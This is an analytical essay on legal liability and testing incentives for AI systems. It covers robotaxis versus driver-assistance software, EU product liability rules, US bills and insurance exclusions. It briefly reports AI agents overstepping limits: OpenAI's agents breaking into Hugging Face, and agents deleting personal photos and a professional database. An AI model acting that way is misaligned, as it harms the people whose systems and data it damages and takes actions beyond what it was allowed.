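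In October 2025, OpenAI's usage policies barred people from using its services for tailored legal or medical advice without a licensed professional's involvement. This made users responsible for finding the professional, whereas Garfield had to name its solicitors before it could open. OpenAI could test whether ChatGPT sends people seeking tailored legal advice to a lawyer by giving it a few hundred settled disputes in which the client badly wants to hear that the case can be reopened.

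## Robotaxis compared with driver-assistance software

Driving is one of the few fields in which companies sell both finished work and software that the customer must supervise. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, sells rides in driverless cars. Tesla mostly sells its driving software to car owners, who must watch the road and correct the software's mistakes. Crashes are also easier to count than bad legal advice, because police, insurers and the federal road-safety regulator keep records of them.

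IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from a research institute funded by American car insurers, explains the usual levels of automation. A Level 2 system needs a driver who stays alert at all times. At Level 3, the driver can stop supervising under certain conditions but must take over when the car asks. A Level 4 system needs no human supervision at all under certain conditions. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is Level 2, and Waymo's cars are Level 4.

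### Who pays after a crash

A Waymo passenger pays for a completed trip, so each ride is a small outcome-based contract. If the car hits a cyclist, the cyclist can claim against Waymo, which has no driver to blame. Waymo can share the loss with an insurer, a careless motorist or the supplier of a faulty part. California requires companies that run driverless cars to have at least $5 million in insurance or similar cover, so even a small operator should be able to pay an ordinary claim.

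Tesla tells FSD users in its manuals to watch the road and makes them responsible for the car. After a crash, the injured person usually claims from the driver's insurer. To recover from Tesla, they have to prove something like a defective design or an inadequate warning. The driver is like the clerk who approves an agent's invoices, but may have only a second or two to intervene. IIHS notes that supervising a car is monotonous and that many drivers trust the software too much.

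A few carmakers have promised to accept responsibility while their systems are driving. Volvo's chief executive said so in 2015, years before the company had such a system to sell. Mercedes-Benz made a similar promise for Drive Pilot, a Level 3 system that in the United States worked only in slow freeway traffic. In July 2025, the Chinese carmaker BYD promised to cover losses caused by its automatic parking in China. Such promises cost a company little when the car is moving slowly or parking. A buyer should check whether the contract includes what the company told the press.

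| Product | What the customer pays for | Who usually pays if the software causes a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo ride | a trip | Waymo or its insurer |
| Tesla robotaxi ride | a trip | Tesla or its insurer |
| Tesla FSD (Supervised) | use of the software | the driver's insurer, plus Tesla if a court finds it at fault |
| Mercedes Drive Pilot | use of the software | the car's insurer or Mercedes, unless the driver ignored a request to take over |

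### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, an older driver-assistance system. He dropped his phone and bent to look for it while pressing the accelerator. The car ran through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV with a couple standing beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

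In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, and valued the victims' losses at $129 million. Tesla's share was $19.5 million for Benavides' estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement, Electrek (2026) reports.

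The plaintiffs said the car lacked three safeguards: a block on using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. The law firm WSHB, which writes from the defence's perspective, says the case also depended on whether Tesla's marketing had suggested that Autopilot could do more than it safely could.

Business groups supporting Tesla's appeal argue that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash. *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026) adds that braking for objects beside the road could make a car stop for imaginary threats and cause other crashes, and warns that verdicts like this will lead companies to drop new safety features. The braking argument is reasonable. The argument that driver-watching cameras and restrictions to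 mapped highways weren't industry custom is weaker, because Cadillac had sold a system with both since 2017.

Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, where the case was still pending in August. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the judgment or cap the punitive damages at three times the compensation (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). Tesla would owe about $170 million in total if the cap is based on its own share of the compensation, but the punitive award is already below the cap if it is based on the full $129 million.

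Punitive damages raise Tesla's liability from a third of the harm to almost 1.9 times the harm. That would give it the full incentive to prevent such crashes if slightly more than half of them ended in a verdict like this one. The real share is probably far smaller, since many victims settle or claim only from the driver. Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026) reports one such settlement in September.

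If a driverless taxi had hit the same SUV, there would have been no driver to bear 67% of the liability, as McGee did. The company would have owed the whole $129 million before any punitive damages, three times Tesla's share. This difference is the best reason to expect a company that sells rides to test more than one that sells software that a driver must supervise.

### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

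British law will assign this responsibility before a crash happens. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a company that wants its car to count as self-driving must apply for authorisation and show that the car will be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver. The company, called an *authorised self-driving entity*, then answers to the regulator for how the car drives. The regulator can fine it, order changes or suspend the authorisation, and hiding safety information can be a crime.

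The act also protects the person in the driver's seat, called the *user-in-charge*, from prosecution for how the car drives itself. That person must still take over when the car issues a proper request. For cars with no user-in-charge, such as robotaxis, a licensed operator has further duties, including dealing with breakdowns. The act restricts marketing that could make people think an unauthorised car can drive itself, so a name like "Full Self-Driving" could be hard to use for a system that needs supervision.

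Compensation mostly follows an older law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. The car's insurer pays the victim first, so an injured pedestrian doesn't have to prove that the software was defective. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, which may be the manufacturer. An insurer with hundreds of similar claims can afford experts to look for a shared fault, so it may be a more determined opponent for the manufacturer than an injured pedestrian would be.

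In June 2025, the government said it would allow small commercial pilots of driverless taxis and buses from spring 2026 and planned to put the full act into effect in the second half of 2027. The authorisation system therefore can't yet show whether clear responsibility leads to more testing.

### Waymo's crashes and insurance claims

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, about 180 instead of 1,020, and 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries, about three instead of 58. These counts include crashes that other drivers caused.

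Waymo counts its own crashes from federally required reports and human drivers' crashes from police records in the same areas. It leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury-crash rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%. Waymo employees have published the method in peer-reviewed papers, most recently one covering 56.7 million miles.

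IIHS provides an outside check, though it also relies on Waymo's mileage figures. Its researchers read the descriptions of crashes from 2021 to 2024 and kept those that a reasonable driver would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 64 such crashes, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same places. Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. The rate of reportable crashes was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little.

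The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out two limits of the IIHS study. The study includes no freeway driving, which accounts for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes, and Waymo's cars often travel empty, so fewer people are in them to be hurt. But empty cars can't explain most of the gap, because airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and Waymo's figures also show 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag inflated in any vehicle.

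Insurance claims bear more directly on who pays. Luigi Di Lillo and colleagues at Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re compared third-party liability claims over 25.3 million driverless Waymo miles with a human baseline based on more than 500,000 claims and 200 billion miles of driving. Waymo had nine property damage claims, 88% fewer than expected, and two injury claims, 92% fewer. Compared only with newer cars, which often have modern safety features, the reductions were still 86% and 90%.

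There were only two injury claims, but the rate for human drivers would have produced about 26, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The study also covers less than a tenth of the miles Waymo had driven by June 2026, and some of its authors worked for Waymo.

These studies measure results on the road, after the software has been tested. Waymo says it checks every new software release against set criteria and assembles the evidence in a *safety case*, a structured argument that the car is safe enough to drive without a human driver. It has also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

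### What Tesla publishes

Tesla publishes the average distance that cars using FSD travel per collision, and says they have far fewer major collisions than human drivers. But these cars also have human drivers, and when a driver takes over in time to prevent a collision, the software's mistake isn't counted. The figure measures how safe the driver and the software are together, so it can't show how safe the software would be alone.

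*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter by a persistent critic of Tesla, counts 950 crashes in the first nine months of 2026 in which a Tesla driver-assistance system was in use and airbags went off. City crashes rose 186% from the year before, and highway crashes rose 160%. Some of that rise comes from people using the software more, though Motorhead says crashes grew faster than miles. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) explains that outsiders have trouble learning what happened in individual crashes because the federal records are redacted.

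Tesla also sells rides itself. It began in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in each car to intervene if necessary, and started removing these monitors on 22 January 2026. According to Motorhead, the cars without monitors drove nearly two million miles through September and had 24 crashes, 15 of them in August and September. Tesla still can't offer paid driverless rides in California.

The Cybercab, a car Tesla designed for this service, had eight crashes in its first two months (Loynds, 2026, *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*). But four of them happened in driverless service at about 5 mph or less, and the two that caused injuries happened in tests with a driver on board (Webtekno, *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*).

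It's too early to say whether Tesla's robotaxis are as safe as Waymo's. Motorhead mentions one injury crash without a monitor. One crash in two million miles could reflect a true rate anywhere from almost zero to about 2.8 per million miles, a range that includes Waymo's rate of 0.67. Comparing all 24 Tesla crashes with Waymo's police-reportable ones would be unfair, because many of Tesla's may have been too minor to report to police. According to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026), Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator that voluntarily releases its driverless mileage.

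Motorhead found that five of Tesla's robotaxi crashes happened while a remote employee was driving. Tesla would probably still have to pay, since it employs the driver and runs the software. But using these crashes to judge the software would mean judging it by a person's driving.

### Did liability cause the testing?

Waymo bears more of its losses than Tesla does with FSD, and it publishes much better evidence of safety. The amounts of money involved make it doubtful that Waymo publishes better evidence because it bears more of its losses, at least for ordinary claims. If that were the reason, the comparison would support the testing inequality.

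If Waymo's claims had continued at the rates in the Swiss Re study for all 271.3 million miles, it would have had about 257 fewer injury claims and 740 fewer property claims than human drivers. Assuming an average cost of $30,000 per injury claim and $6,000 per property claim, that would have saved about $12 million. Even if injury claims against a rich company cost ten times as much, the saving would be only about $82 million, compared with the $5.6 billion Waymo raised from investors in 2024 alone.

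A single verdict like *Benavides* would cost 20 times as much as those avoided claims, so the fear of a rare disaster could explain more of the testing. But a robotaxi company also has a more basic reason to test, which is that it can't sell rides unless the car drives well with nobody in the driver's seat to correct mistakes. Waymo began as a Google project in 2009 and didn't open its driverless service to the public until 2020, so it spent years on development before it could owe a paying passenger anything.

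Permits also matter, as licence conditions do for AI law firms. Losing permission and public trust cost Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, far more than compensating a pedestrian its car had injured. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco knocked the pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her, stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise reportedly settled with her for between $8 million and $12 million. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, accusing it of withholding video of the dragging, and Cruise halted its driverless service nationwide. General Motors gave up on robotaxis in December 2024 after spending more than $10 billion.

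Reporting rules also make the comparison harder. Since 2021, robotaxi companies have had to report many minor crashes to the federal regulator, while makers of driver-assistance software have had to report mainly serious ones. Some of Waymo's openness therefore began as a legal duty, though it chose to publish its mileage. The cars also drive in different places. FSD owners can use the software on snowy roads and rural highways across the country, while Waymo's published comparison covers surface streets in five mostly warm areas.

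Comparing Tesla's taxis with its customers' cars is more useful, because it removes differences between companies. Tesla lets owners use FSD almost anywhere, under their own supervision. For its own taxis, it used a modified version of the software, kept the cars inside a limited area and put an employee in every car for the first seven months. Texas didn't yet require a state permit for driverless cars when the service began, so a permit requirement can't explain that caution. Publicity or the danger of removing the driver might explain it. Still, Tesla limited where its own taxis could drive, which is one of the safeguards the *Benavides* plaintiffs said it should have built into the Model S.

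Liability also does little about rule-breaking that hurts nobody. In late 2025, the Austin school district reported that Waymo's cars had illegally passed its stopped school buses at least 19 times. The federal regulator, NHTSA, is considering a petition that accuses Tesla's robotaxis, about 1,000 vehicles, of speeding in school zones (*ODI Resume*, 2026). A company whose cars do either can still collect the fare, and if nobody is hurt, nobody will claim damages. Waymo recalled its software over the school bus violations after the district's cameras had recorded them and federal investigators had become involved.

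The driving evidence therefore can't show how much of a company's testing is due to liability. It does show that a company can accept responsibility for nearly every mistake its AI makes and still sell the service at scale. At the assumed claim costs, Waymo's ordinary claims would come to about half a cent a mile. If a provider says no business could survive full responsibility for an agent's mistakes, it needs to explain why its agent is harder to insure than a car.

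The evidence also suggests that companies respond to liability partly by limiting what the AI may do. Mercedes accepted responsibility in slow traffic, BYD in parking spaces and Tesla in parts of a few cities. Similarly, the provider of an invoice agent could guarantee only payments below $5,000 to known suppliers and send the rest to a person. It may run fewer tests than a provider that promises to handle every invoice, because it has fewer dangerous situations to test.

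## European product liability law and the line between software and services

European law holds manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, but companies that provide services are usually liable only if they fail to take reasonable care. This distinction separates Tesla, which mostly sells a product, from Waymo, which sells a service. A provider that switches from selling AI software to selling finished work might therefore seem to escape strict liability.

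*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces a 1985 product liability directive, under which lawyers disagreed about whether software was a product. The new rules apply to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. The original wording was "after 9 December", which would have left products first sold on that day covered by neither directive, so the EU corrected it in May 2026.

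### Products, related services and information

The new directive counts all software, including AI systems, as a product, whether a company installs it on a device, hosts it online or rents it out by subscription. In the United States, software sold as a service has typically carried less liability than products, as McCarty (2026) notes in *New legislation would apply product liability principles to AI*.

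A *related service* is a digital service that a product needs for one of its functions, such as the supply of live traffic data to a navigation system. The directive treats it as a component of the product if the manufacturer supplies it or consents to its use. If wrong data from a temperature-control service makes a smart fridge spoil someone's food, the fridge's manufacturer can be liable.

Other services fall outside the directive, even when they cause the same harm. A product claim depends on whether the product was as safe as the public may expect, while a claim over a service usually depends on whether someone did the work carefully. The European Commission proposed special liability rules for services in 1990 but later withdrew them. Hosted software now counts as a product, and a section title in *Neue europäische Produkthaftung*, a German academic volume, describes this as "service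 liability through the back door".

Information isn't a product either. In the *KRONE* case (2021), an Austrian newspaper told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction, but the EU's Court of Justice held that the newspaper wasn't a defective product. A chatbot's maker could argue that bad medical advice from the chatbot is also just information. That argument would be weaker for an agent that acts on its own conclusions, for instance by sending a prescription to a pharmacy.

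### The same AI sold as software and as a result

Suppose a European country allowed AI to renew prescriptions, as Utah does. A developer's AI renews two medicines that are dangerous together, and the patient has internal bleeding that costs her €50,000 in treatment and lost pay.

If the developer licensed the AI to a clinic, the patient can sue the developer without proving carelessness. The clinic didn't make the software, so to sue the clinic she would need a claim under national law, such as negligence.

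Suppose a renewal company runs the same AI on its own computers and sells patients only the finished renewal, for €10. A patient injured by a defect in the software can still sue the developer. The developer placed the software on the market when it supplied the renewal company, and anyone injured by a defective product can claim, not just its buyer.

The renewal company is in the same position as the clinic. In *Dutrueux* (2011), a defective heated mattress burned a 13-year-old during surgery in a French hospital. The Court of Justice held that the old directive didn't govern the hospital's liability, because the hospital had only used the mattress. France could apply its own strict liability rule to the hospital as long as the patient could also sue the manufacturer.

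The answer is less certain if the renewal company built the AI itself and never supplied it to anyone, but the company is very probably still strictly liable. The definition of a manufacturer includes a company that develops a product for its own use. A manufacturer isn't liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service, but putting into service includes the first commercial use in the EU of a product that nobody has placed on the market.

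*Veedfald* (2001), an older case, supports this reading. A Danish hospital flushed a donated kidney with a defective fluid made in a hospital pharmacy, and the fluid ruined the kidney. The Court of Justice held that using the fluid in treatment was enough to put it into circulation, even though nobody had sold it.

| Who made the AI and who uses it | Strict liability claim | Claim under national law |
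|---|---|---|
| Developer licenses it to a clinic | against the developer | against the clinic |
| Developer licenses it to a company that sells renewals | against the developer | against the renewal company |
| Renewal company builds it and keeps it to itself | probably against the renewal company | against the renewal company |

Selling results therefore mostly shifts the strict liability claim to whoever made the software. The claim may stay with the renewal company if it offers patients an app under its own name. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that sells an agent under its own brand counts as a manufacturer even if another company developed it. If the underlying language model was defective, the patient could also sue its developer, since the model is a component.

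Still, a company that sells only results has some practical advantages. The patient may not know which software renewed her prescription, or that software was involved. A distributor that can't name its supplier within a month can become liable itself, but a company that only uses software isn't a distributor. Putting into service is also defined as requiring the first use to be "in the Union", so a company that built its own AI, ran it in America and sent only the results to Europe could argue that it never put the AI into service there.

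### Losses outside the directive

The directive covers only damage suffered by natural persons, and only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and loss of data. It excludes property used only for work and data used even partly for work.

| Loss | Covered if a defect caused it? |
|---|---|
| A patient's stroke after a wrong refusal to renew a blood thinner | yes |
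| A cyclist's broken leg and bicycle after a robotaxi crash | yes |
| Family photos that an agent deletes | yes, unless the family can restore them at no cost |
| The headphone shop's $200 refund | no, because the shop is a company and lost only money |
| Lemkin's database of executives | no, because it was professional data |
| Moffatt's overpaid airfare | no, because the loss was purely financial |
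| Mobley's rejected job applications | no, because discrimination alone doesn't count |

Most errors by customer-service, invoice and hiring agents fall in the bottom four rows. Consumers who lose only money are in the same position as businesses. ActuIA cites JPMorgan Chase, which warned in October 2026 that customers who give an AI agent their bank login would bear any resulting losses. The directive wouldn't help those customers recover the money from the agent's seller, though contract or negligence law might.

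An insurer that has paid an injured person can take over that person's claim, so recurring faults are more likely to be discovered, as with self-driving cars in Britain.

### What makes an AI system defective

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect, or that the law requires. Courts consider foreseeable use, including use by inattentive people, and any ability the product has to keep learning after sale. The test does not cover how well the product performs, so an agent that resolves 40% of conversations when its seller promised 70% is not defective for that reason alone.

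According to the directive's introductory recitals, which explain how the European Union intends courts to apply the rules, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. The recitals also state that warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe, so telling users to check an agent's output wouldn't protect its maker from an injury claim.

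The recitals also let a court treat a product as defective when it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. Lawmakers presumably had physical products like pacemakers in mind, but every customer of a hosted agent may be using the same version, so one successful claim could make later ones much easier.

### How claimants get evidence

The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, which is hard when the evidence is on the provider's servers. Once the claim is plausible, a court can order the provider to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. It can also require the provider to present the evidence in an understandable form. If the provider doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.

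A European court might therefore see test results like those that Workday kept secret in California. Under the recitals, courts should protect legal privilege, but Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies, warns that many member states don't extend it to communications with in-house lawyers. A company could respond by keeping fewer records, since the duty to disclose covers only evidence at its disposal. However, a court can make the company compile that evidence into a new document.

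Keeping few records is also risky for a provider, because a court must presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The recitals list machine learning as a source of such complexity, and the claimant doesn't have to explain how the AI works. Courts must also presume a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned or failed to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered.

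The provider can rebut all these presumptions, most obviously with good logs and test results. If the renewal AI's log shows that it flagged the dangerous combination and a pharmacist overrode the warning, the provider has a strong rebuttal. Without a log, the provider may have no evidence to counter the patient's plausible account.

Making claims easier to prove can make testing profitable for the provider. Suppose the AI handles a million renewals a year, one in 10,000 causes an injury costing €50,000, and a €1 million testing programme would halve that rate. Testing would prevent €2.5 million of harm. If one victim in five can prove a claim, the provider saves €500,000 in compensation, so it loses €500,000 overall. If the presumptions raise that share to three in five, the provider saves €1.5 million, which is more than the programme costs.

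### Testing as a defence

Liability is strict, so careful testing is not in itself a defence. But a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge didn't allow anyone to discover the defect. Under the recitals, this means the most advanced knowledge accessible, regardless of what the manufacturer knew.

This standard is hard for providers of AI agents to meet. Researchers have published many tests that tempt agents into breaking rules, and a provider that never ran them can't easily claim that nobody could have found the fault. A provider that ran every known test and still missed a new kind of failure has a better argument, though the recital on unexpected behaviour counts against it. No court has yet had to reconcile that recital with this standard.

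The relevant period also includes the time when the manufacturer controls the product, which lasts as long as it can supply updates. A hosted agent may remain under the manufacturer's control for its whole life. If, in 2028, researchers publish a way to expose a dangerous fault, a provider still running its 2027 agent would probably need to try it.

A manufacturer can also normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. It can't use this defence if the defect came from software or an update under its control, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. A provider that switches its product to a new model therefore can't use the defence for faults the new model introduces.

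Victims generally have ten years from the product's release to sue, but a substantial modification restarts the period. An update or an AI system's continuous learning can be such a modification. Under the general definition, a substantial modification must both create or increase a hazard and alter the product in a way that the manufacturer's first risk assessment didn't foresee.

### Contracts and shared responsibility

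A company can't limit or exclude its liability to an injured person by contract, and national law can't cap it either. So *s* in the earlier inequality is close to 1 for any covered injury, as long as the company can pay. Germany's old law capped liability for personal injuries from a single defect at €85 million. In *Regierungsentwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts wird kritisch gesehen* (2026), the German industry federation BDI objects to losing such limits, to the disclosure duties and to covering software at all.

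Only the victim's own fault, not someone else's mistake, can reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim. If the clinic's doctor approved the dangerous renewal after a ten-second look, the patient can still recover full compensation from the developer. If the *Benavides* crash had happened under these rules and a court had found the car defective, Tesla would have owed the victims full compensation instead of a third of it. Tesla could then have tried to recover part of that from the driver.

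A company that pays the patient can seek repayment from other liable companies under national law. A manufacturer can agree in advance not to seek repayment from a small software company whose component it uses. The directive doesn't provide for such agreements with large companies, so it is unclear how far a big model developer could rely on its usual liability cap when a provider seeks repayment.

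The rules do not apply yet, so no court decisions show whether they lead to more testing. Advice to companies gives a little early evidence. Reed Smith recommends mapping legal exposure, organising evidence, reviewing contracts, auditing cybersecurity and updates, and checking insurance. Only the audit is likely to make a product safer, though companies would perhaps not go to a law firm for advice on testing.

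### Which countries are ready

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. By late summer, according to Reed Smith, Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, 12 had drafts and seven had taken first steps. The other five, including Spain and Greece, had shown no public progress.

Germany has since enacted its law. Januschewsky (2026) reports in *Neue Produkthaftung* that parliament passed it on 8 October and that the official gazette published it on 27 October. Austria's justice ministry had consulted on a draft, but by 4 December the government had not sent a bill to parliament.

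Delay matters because a directive generally doesn't bind private companies until a country puts it into national law. Courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive where they can, but a Spanish patient may still find it harder to use the new presumptions than a German patient.

National versions of the directive will also differ. Finland doesn't allow the state-of-the-art defence, while Germany keeps it for most products. Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", which might make the presumptions easier to obtain. Reed Smith doubts that the directive permits the weaker wording, so the Court of Justice may have to decide.

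### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the Commission also proposed the AI Liability Directive, for claims that depend on fault. It would have helped victims obtain evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, let courts presume that a company's carelessness had caused the AI's harmful output. It would have covered any loss that national law compensates and let companies claim, so it could have helped with financial loss and discrimination. But it excluded claims for breach of contract, which a business would normally bring if its AI provider failed to deliver what it promised.

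The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October 2026 debate in the European Parliament about bringing it back. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared harmful AI to a phone charger that explodes in someone's house, for which the manufacturer has to pay.

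The charger is a poor example, because the new product rules already cover most such injuries if software causes them. Van Sparrentak's demand to extend liability to testing and development is stronger. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face couldn't claim under the product directive because it is a company, and a developer might also argue that a model still in testing was neither on the market nor in service. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviews the Italian socialist Brando Benifei, who also supports new legislation, about how hard it is to assign responsibility among the companies behind an AI system.

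Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that Europe already has a full rulebook in the AI Act, its main law regulating AI systems. Companies do face costs from overlapping rules, and fault-based claims already exist in every member state. But the AI Act works mainly through regulators and fines, and doesn't itself give victims compensation. Parts of it aren't yet in force, and a package that Kokalari had led through Parliament delayed a core part.

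### The American AI LEAD Act

In the United States, product liability is mostly state law, and courts haven't settled whether AI software is a product. The AI LEAD Act, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products nationwide. PolicyRisk lists four grounds for suing a developer: careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken express promise, and a product that was dangerous when sold. Only the last resembles the European rule, because a design claim would require proof of carelessness.

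A deployer would be liable if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it, according to PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act*. The European directive also treats a company that substantially modifies a product as its manufacturer, but leaves misuse by a deployer to national law.

The U.S. Senate's *S. 2937* (2025) may protect more victims than the directive does. Its section on developer liability is headed "harm to business or consumer", and a separate title deals with "unconscionable" limits on liability, so some disclaimers in AI contracts could become unenforceable. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* explains that individuals, state attorneys general and the U.S. Attorney General could sue within four years. State attorneys general could be especially useful when an agent harms thousands of people too slightly for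 any of them to hire a lawyer.

The bill would also apply to lawsuits over harm that happened before it became law, which Barnes & Thornburg says may raise fairness and due process problems. Covering past harm would do little to encourage testing, since providers can no longer prevent those injuries.

Peter Welch and Angus King joined the bill's sponsors in March 2026, but PolicySoup still lists it as in committee. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), last updated in August, lists only one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which concerns intimate images published without consent.

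## Insurance for AI agents

Under the new European rules, a company can't use a contract to escape liability to someone its software injures, but it can insure against it. The insurer then pays the victim, and the provider pays a premium whether or not its agent harms anyone. The provider's financial incentive to test therefore depends on how the insurer sets the premium and what it requires before offering cover.

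### How an insurer can reward testing

The provider in the earlier example has an agent that makes 1,000 errors a year, each causing a $500 loss. It could halve the number of errors by spending $200,000 on testing. Suppose it must pay for every loss in full and every error is discovered.

| Insurance | Provider's yearly saving from testing | Worth $200,000? |
|---|---|---|
| None | $250,000 | yes |
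| Full cover at one price for every provider | $0 | no |
| The same, but the provider pays the first $100 of each loss | $50,000 | no |
| Full cover, with a premium equal to the expected claims | $250,000 | yes |

The $100 in the third row is a *deductible*, the part of each loss that the policyholder pays. The deductible would have to be more than $400 to justify this testing, which would leave the provider with very little insurance. A deductible works even less well for disasters. If the agent has a 1% chance each year of causing a $50 million loss, a $1 million deductible leaves the provider with an expected loss of $10,000 a year, the same as under a $1 million liability cap.

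A premium that follows expected claims preserves the provider's full incentive to test, provided the insurer can tell a tested agent from an untested one. The insurer can do this for common errors by counting claims over time, but most providers will go decades without the 1% disaster, so for that risk it has to examine the tests themselves. The examination must also cost less than the net gain to society from testing, which is only $50,000 in this example. A certificate that many insurers and customers accept would spread the cost.

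An insurer can also refuse to cover an untested agent, or exclude failures that a standard test would have caught. As with Microsoft's copyright commitment, a provider may learn only after a claim that it broke a condition.

Insurance could do the most good for providers too poor to pay for the harm they cause, but they have little reason to buy it, as Shavell pointed out in his article on companies that can't pay. A start-up with $1 million in assets would pay about $500,000 a year to insure the $50 million risk, when its own expected loss without insurance is only $10,000. Such a start-up will probably buy full cover only if its customers or the law require it, as the law does for English solicitors.

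### AI exclusions in 2026

Most insurers still cover AI unintentionally, through policies that neither explicitly include nor exclude it. This is known as *silent cover*. More than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents may come from such policies, according to a study described in Rosanes's *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which produced the study with researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI and elsewhere, sells AI insurance and so benefits if buyers distrust their old policies. Whatever the true share, silent cover does little to encourage testing, because an insurer that never asks about an agent can't charge less for a safe one.

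In 2026, insurers took steps to end silent cover. The Insurance Services Office (ISO) writes standard forms that appear in more than 80% of American property and casualty policies. In January it introduced three optional AI exclusions for general liability insurance, which covers businesses for injuries and damage to outsiders. Insurance Journal (2026) describes these exclusions and a broader one from the insurer W.R. Berkley.

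| Exclusion | Insurance it changes | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | general liability | bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI |
| CG 40 48 | general liability | only personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI |
| CG 35 08 | liability for products and completed work | bodily injury and property damage arising out of generative AI |
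| Berkley's "absolute" exclusion | professional, directors' and fiduciary liability | claims over almost any use or development of AI |

"Personal and advertising injury" includes defamation and some invasions of privacy. If a business's agent falsely accused a customer of theft, either of the first two forms could remove the business's cover for the customer's claim.

None of the three ISO forms matters much for the $200 refund, because general liability insurance doesn't normally cover a purely financial loss. A provider would look to professional liability insurance, also called errors and omissions cover, so Berkley's exclusion is more serious than the ISO forms for companies that sell an agent's work. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that AI exclusions are spreading through both kinds of policy and that most businesses haven't checked theirs.

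*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that more than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026. It also cites The Information's finding that state regulators had approved over 80% of large insurers' requests. By mid-2026, there were 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions across 49 states, according to Hinton's *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (2026).

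These figures overstate how much cover insurers have withdrawn so far. Erin Kenneally, whose company assesses AI risk for insurers, told Hinton that an insurer may file an exclusion without ever using it. AIG, for example, obtained the option to use one but said it had no current plans to do so.

An exclusion makes the provider bear the loss, which gives a provider with money more reason to test. But the exclusion applies whether the provider has run 5,000 tests or none, so testing can't restore the cover. Companies also won't respond to an exclusion they don't know about, and Kenneally thinks many don't know their policies have changed.

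### What counts as "arising out of" AI

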